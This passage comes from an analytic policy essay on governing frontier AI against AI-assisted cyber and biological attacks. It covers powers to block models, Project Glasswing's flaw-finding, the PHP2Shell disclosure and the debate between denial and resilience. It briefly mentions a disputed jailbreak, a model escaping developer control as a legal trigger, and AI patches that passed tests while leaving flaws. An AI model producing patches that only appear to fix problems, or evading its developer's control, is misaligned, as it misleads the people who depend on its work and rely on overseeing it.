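Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application may involve. Requiring that sign-off would be a weak safeguard, because all three departments answer to the president. Suppose that three bodies must all agree to a block, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of approving one made for bad reasons. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve it is one in 1,000. If they all do what the president wants, it is about one in ten. A stronger safeguard would need at least one vote to belong to somebody the president can't dismiss.

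Requiring more votes also makes justified blocks harder to impose. If each of the three bodies independently approved a justified block promptly nine times in ten, all three would do so only 73 per cent of the time. A sensible compromise might let one official impose a block immediately, but require the other bodies to agree before it could last more than a few days.

The effect of adding controllers also depends on what they have to agree on. If all of them must consent before a company can release a model, adding more makes release harder, and any of them can use a veto to extract favours. Adding more protects the company and its users if they must all agree to block a model.

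#### Public evidence

Publication would probably have helped most in June, because the whole dispute was about how dangerous one jailbreak was. The government had a fair reason not to publish a working technique before Anthropic had fixed it. But it could have shown the evidence to independent testers straight away and released a summary afterwards.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. With an agreed scale, the two sides would at least have had to say exactly where they disagreed.

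The government finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by the August deadline but would not disclose the contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The big companies had read it by then, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), so a small developer that had not seen the framework could hardly prepare for the tests.

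#### Courts and Congress

A court that takes months to rule offers little protection against an order that lasts 18 days. Legion's lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but it ended without a ruling that would bind the government next time. For such a lawsuit to be useful, a judge would have to hear it within days and see the secret evidence.

Two drafts would give the government an explicit power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on one in September, which would also override state AI laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October, under which the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack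 or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026).

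The June order would have failed this test if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, but a judge could have ruled either way if Sacks's description was the correct one. The government would have had to present evidence in both cases.

But Anthropic would benefit from a high threshold, and its draft would let companies pay their own evaluators. The word "imminent" could also exclude the cases that most worry supporters of denial. A model that added a one in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed ten million people would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year, but a judge might well find that the harm was not imminent.

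Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, days before the government blocked Anthropic's own models. On 1 December he was still asking Congress for rules covering every frontier company. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

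## Relying on stronger defenders against AI-assisted attacks

Any power Congress creates to block dangerous models would mostly delay attackers' access to them. Anthropic expected rivals to match Claude Mythos Preview within a year, and whether defenders can outmatch attackers depends on what they do during the delay. Software is the best place to look for evidence, because some defenders there had a strong model before most attackers did, and the results are partly public.

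### Glasswing's head start

Project Glasswing aims to have the people who build important software find and fix its flaws before attackers get a model that can find the same ones. At the launch Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). The partners searched their own code, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

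Anthropic reported that by 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Mythos also built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates a browser uses to verify that it has reached a real bank. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, which protects many people who never applied to use Mythos.

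### Finding outruns fixing

Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks the open-source flaws it has found. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 as fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

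Anthropic (2026) puts the number of fixes at 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this differs from VulnCheck's count because Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counts only the ledger entries with the status "fixed". Neither number includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products, so both understate what Glasswing has done. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in a striking headline.

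The choice of count matters most for the trend. The table combines the November figures with those from VulnCheck's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | Early September | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers, by the ledger | 2,298 | 5,083 | 2,785 |
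| Fixed, by Anthropic's count | 421 | 629 | 208 |
| Fixed, by the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |

VulnCheck emphasises the 15, which looks like a collapse. The 208 is probably closer to the truth, but even at that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the reports they already have, with no new ones arriving.

Many of those reports don't deserve a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic and has published 34. Of those 34, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine still await a verdict. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The dangerous part of the backlog is therefore smaller than it looks, but somebody has to read every report to find it. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow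 down. Defenders with a very good tool for finding flaws can therefore exhaust the volunteers everybody relies on to fix them.

AI should also help defenders fix software flaws, but the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic says that businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than open-source projects did, mainly because the businesses were repairing their own code. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place, which may be worse than no patch if it leads people to stop worrying. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so this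 weakness may not last.

A released patch also protects nobody until someone installs it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. The waterworks that the five people have in mind may well take longer, since its operators can't easily switch off the pumps to update them.

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the rise in vulnerability discovery. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

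At that steady share, 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws is 1,400. If the share hasn't changed while the total has more than doubled, the number of flaws that attackers exploit has more than doubled too. Of the 442 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic, two have been exploited, where the general rate would suggest about six. Anthropic may have reached those flaws before attackers did, the flaws may not have been worth attacking, or attackers may need more time.

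### The PHP emergency

In October defenders had to deal with a flaw that nearly all of them shared, in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites. An outside audit had found the flaw in 2024, but no one knew how to use it to take over a server, and each possible repair threatened to break existing websites or extensions. The volunteers and staff on PHP's security team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stalled and restarted for months (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the language, later called this a structural failure and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

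In 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how to exploit that weakness together with another, a pair that others named PHP2Shell. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes what followed as a months-long coordinated disclosure. The Foundation and the researchers kept the details secret while the largest web hosts prepared, so that much of the web would be safe before attackers could study the fix.

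The secret largely held until the last few days. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that somebody tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the public patches. The attacker had either stolen the details or found them independently. The Foundation says that the software company Chainguard then broke the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, a forum user who didn't know about the embargo also revealed the news.

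The Foundation had to go public earlier than planned. It issued an urgent warning on the evening of 20 October and released the patches the next day. Rather than wait to see whether they could patch in time, many operators took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the Dutch government switched off its main public portals and DigiD, the login residents use for official services, and that Britain, Finland and France also suspended some services. These closures were precautions and don't mean that anyone had broken in.

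The security company watchTowr saw attackers using various tools they had written with AI, but none had worked by 21 October. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Adrian Sanabria, who followed the case closely, wrote in its second week that the public exploits did not seem to work. Calif and another firm apparently had working exploits and kept them private.

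Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* on 23 November that another flaw had reopened the same route. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or older, and Sanabria points out that PHP is also built into routers and storage devices more than a decade old, which their owners may never update.

### What the PHP case can show

This was a success for defenders because researchers using AI found out how dangerous two old flaws were before criminals made much use of them, and the most important hosts had time to prepare.

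Whittaker acknowledges that luck helped a good deal, because the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. The next pair might be easy. The defence also depended on a little denial, since a small circle kept dangerous knowledge from everybody else for about two months while patches were prepared. The secret nearly got out before the patches were ready. This should discourage anyone who hopes to keep a model's weights secret for decades, though it offers mild encouragement to those who need only a few months.

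The response temporarily cut people in several countries off from public services because of attacks that mostly never came. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. It's hard to say, since the alarm is partly why so many people patched. But a country could not shut down its portals for every serious flaw in a year with 100,000 of them.

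The case can't show that outmatching would prevent something rarer and worse. One emergency ending without disaster would be unsurprising even if half of all such emergencies ended in disaster. Ten in a row would still end safely about one time in 20 if the chance of disaster were 26 per cent each time. Ruling out a chance of one in 10,000 by the same standard would take about 30,000 emergencies without a disaster. No society will collect that much evidence, and the attackers would change long before it could.

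The 1.4 per cent figure has a similar limitation, because it gives the same weight to an exploit that defaces a florist's website as to one that shuts down a hospital group for a month. Almost all of the harm may come from a handful of cases, and an average share doesn't show how bad the worst one will be.

### Nonproliferation and its critics

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for denial in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Toner summarises it, their plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict where they go, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with an attack. Under a separate part of the paper's strategy, rival states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by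 threatening sabotage.

The plan is appealing largely because it would close several of the five people's routes at once without requiring a waterworks with two computer technicians to outsmart an AI.

Toner replies that the plan aims at the wrong target. A government can try to control the frontier, meaning whatever the best model is at the time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. A fixed capability gets cheaper to reach over time, while the frontier stays expensive. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants but end up watching anybody with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

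Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even the actual nuclear precedent is attractive. They write for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because uranium is a bottleneck. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) adds that confining AI to a few companies concentrates power and makes those companies single points of failure. Every Mythos 5 partner lost the model at once one evening in June, which fits that worry well.

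The best reply on behalf of Hendrycks and his coauthors is that defence works only if attackers are denied access to strong models. Once a patch is out, someone with a strong model can compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw and attack everybody who hasn't updated yet. If updating takes three months and writing the exploit takes an afternoon, releasing a strong model to everyone helps the attackers first. On this view, the thousands of open reports in Anthropic's ledger are an argument for holding the strongest models back.

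Toner accepts a good part of this. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", and favours lengthening it by delaying open releases somewhat and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier so that defenders can start sooner. She also finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation want something similar when pressed, and that they worry at least as much about AI escaping human control but mention terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Hendrycks and his coauthors, however, do appear to want the restrictions to last indefinitely, so she disagrees with them.

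In 2025, OpenAI was already saying that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun. If a buffer lasts a year or two, most of this one has gone. Anyone who relies on stronger defenders should be able to point to the vaccines, masks and monitoring that governments have built since then. Toner doesn't promise that the approach will work. If AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

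Supporters of resilience have a strong reply, which is that denial leaves no protection once it fails. The flaw in the waterworks' software exists whether or not the five people have an AI model, and a patch protects against them, a hostile state and a talented teenager. The defender also doesn't have to work out who intends harm, which banks, the FBI and AI companies have all failed to do. Defences also build up over time, whereas a ban on a fixed capability becomes less effective. A country that spent ten years on denial alone and then lost control of a model's weights would have only ten-year-old defences against the attackers.

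Both replies are good, and for software they are fairly compatible. Restricting access for a few months and using the time to fix flaws is better than restricting it permanently or not at all. But Glasswing suggests that fixing flaws deserves a much larger share of the money and attention than it has had.

### Why disease is harder

Relying on stronger defenders suits software about as well as it could suit anything. One programmer's repair can reach millions of machines within hours, and an attack that gets through usually hits one target at a time. There are exceptions, such as old routers and waterworks. Defenders have almost none of these advantages against an engineered disease, because nobody can immunize eight billion people overnight and a single release may be enough to cause a pandemic.

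Several defenses would still matter after an attacker got hold of a capable model. Toner, who stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert, lists disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccines and antivirals, and screening of DNA orders.

#### Detection and protective equipment

A simple outbreak shows how monitoring and protective measures work together. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people, and each infected person infects two others five days later. Nobody responds until monitoring detects the disease. After that, masks, cleaner air and staying at home prevent some share of further infections.

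| When measures start | New infections around day 100, if measures prevent 40% | If measures prevent 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | 18,000 | 18 |
| Day 30 | 82,000 | 280 |
| Day 60 | 1.8 million | 69,000 |
| Never | 105 million | 105 million |

Preventing 60 per cent of infections instead of 40 makes an enormous difference, because this outbreak shrinks when more than half are prevented. Starting early matters nearly as much. If measures prevent 40 per cent, starting on day 60 instead of day 30 leads to more than 20 times as many new infections.

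Early detection therefore matters a lot. Suppose a city of ten million tests its sewage for unfamiliar genetic material, and the test can detect a virus once one resident in 1,000 has it. The city would detect the virus about 33 days after the initial 100 infections. With a test ten times as sensitive, it would take only 17 days. But an attacker might release the virus in a dozen cities at once, or pick one that spreads for weeks before anybody feels ill. A laboratory that finds an unfamiliar sequence also still has to persuade a government to act.

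A respirator that filters out particles works about as well against an AI-designed virus as against ordinary flu, provided that the disease spreads through the air and people wear their respirators. At $30 each, reusable respirators for everyone on Earth would cost about $240 billion. That is less than a quarter of what Bostrom's panopticon would cost in a single year, and it wouldn't involve recording anyone. More realistically, governments would start with the people who keep hospitals, power and food running. But they would have to buy, store and replace the equipment for years without an emergency, and politicians cut that sort of spending first.

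#### Vaccines

Vaccines come too late for the first wave. Despite extraordinarily fast development, regulators authorised the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Even if they met it, the 100 days would begin at detection, and factories would then have to make billions of doses. In the table's outbreak, masks and monitoring determine whether the epidemic is still manageable enough for a vaccine to end it.

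AI may shorten vaccine design considerably, but it does less to speed up clinical trials, supply glass vials or overcome vaccine refusal. An attacker could also choose a virus that evades existing immunity, or hold a second one in reserve. This is presumably why Toner prefers vaccines and antivirals that work against whole families of viruses, along with factories that can switch quickly to a new product, since neither requires guessing which virus an attacker will use.

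#### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from a computer file normally requires turning the file into physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Strictly speaking, this is still a form of denial, but it restricts access to a material rather than to an AI model. It works the same whether a small group got its instructions from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so nobody has to search the group's computers.

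The ways around DNA screening resemble the ways around compute controls. A customer can split an order among companies that don't share records, buy short pieces and join them, or find a supplier in a country without rules. A laboratory can buy a benchtop machine and make the DNA itself. An AI model might also suggest a sequence that does the same job as a listed one without resembling anything on the list. Sharing records between companies would close some of these gaps, but it would also create a central file on what biologists are working on.

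None of these layers has to be perfect. Suppose that screening stops nine groups in ten, that nine in ten of the remainder fail at the laboratory work, and that health authorities contain nine in ten of the outbreaks that follow. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, and 100 attempts in a decade would carry a total risk of just under 10 per cent. That is near the limit assumed at the outset, but the calculation assumes that AI-assisted groups fail in the laboratory as often as everyone else. If AI raised their success rate there from one in ten to one in two, the total risk would be about 39 per cent. The combined failure rate of screening and containment would then have to fall by four-fifths to bring the risk back to its original level.

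The argument for withholding the most helpful models is much stronger for biology than for software. In biology, refusals harm few honest users, and the other layers of defense are not ready. Even a committed supporter of relying on stronger defenders could accept limits there without wanting similar limits on hacking tools, which many defenders need.

### Whether outmatching avoids surveillance

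Many defenses against AI-assisted attacks, such as patching servers, filtering the air in schools and stockpiling masks, require no surveillance. Sewage testing reveals little about any one person when it pools waste from thousands of people, but it reveals more when the sample comes from a single aircraft or apartment block.

Other parts of defence are more intrusive. Anthropic advises organisations to keep comprehensive logs to spot intruders, and those logs also record what employees do all day. An AI system that looks for attacks inside a network has to inspect nearly all of the network's traffic. Once an epidemic starts, health officials want to know who met whom, and governments may close borders and confine people to their homes.

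Outmatching and denial differ in who gets watched and why. A hospital that monitors its own network is protecting its own property and can stop at the edge of it, whereas denial has to search for a few plotters among everyone who might have the means. But this difference could vanish after a serious attack. The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in response to September 11, and a government that had just lost a million citizens to an engineered virus would probably add surveillance to defenses such as masks. Supporters of outmatching therefore have to count the surveillance that would follow a failure, just as supporters of denial have to count the years of surveillance before one.

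### Who gets the best defences

Outmatching also concentrates power, because someone has to choose which defenders get the best tools first. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another of its vetting programmes in October, creating three tiers of access. A bank in the top tier can search its systems with a model that its smaller competitor can't use. The PHP embargo worked similarly. Telling the biggest hosts first was sensible because it protected the most websites while sharing the secret with the fewest people, but it also gave customers a reason to leave small hosts for big ones.

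Searching for flaws produces a list that would be dangerous if stolen. By November Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, leaving nearly 33,000 it had not reported. Outside reviewers have examined only about a sixth of the candidates, so nobody knows how many of the rest are real or serious. If even one in 100 of the unreported candidates would let an attacker into an important system, the list would give a thief more than 300 ways in, without the need for a strong model. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the details until somebody can check and fix the flaws, but Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company mostly asks outsiders to trust it.

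Anthropic's newer scanning service, described in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), partly solves this problem. A project can ask to have its code scanned regularly for free, so its volunteers benefit from the strongest models without Anthropic having to give thousands of strangers access to them. But the volunteers have to sort through the unchecked findings themselves, and Anthropic still decides whose software to scan and with what.

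This power is milder than the power to deny people AI altogether. An organisation that loses its place in Glasswing keeps the fixes it has installed, and everyone who uses wolfSSL benefits from the repair whether or not Anthropic favours them. Someone a government cuts off from AI gets nothing. The privilege also fades if everyone can use the model, or one as good, within a year.

But it matters whether the privilege fades. Defenders have some lasting advantages over attackers with equally good AI. They can read their own source code, test it before release and redesign what they can't repair. If those advantages are large enough, the best models can eventually go to everybody. If they aren't, defenders need better AI than attackers, so someone has to hold back each new model from everyone else until defenders have used it. This rolling denial of the newest models would be much easier to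 enforce than a permanent ban on a fixed capability, since only a handful of companies can build them and no one has to inspect home computers. It would also keep those companies, and whichever governments and partners they chose, permanently several months ahead of everyone else.
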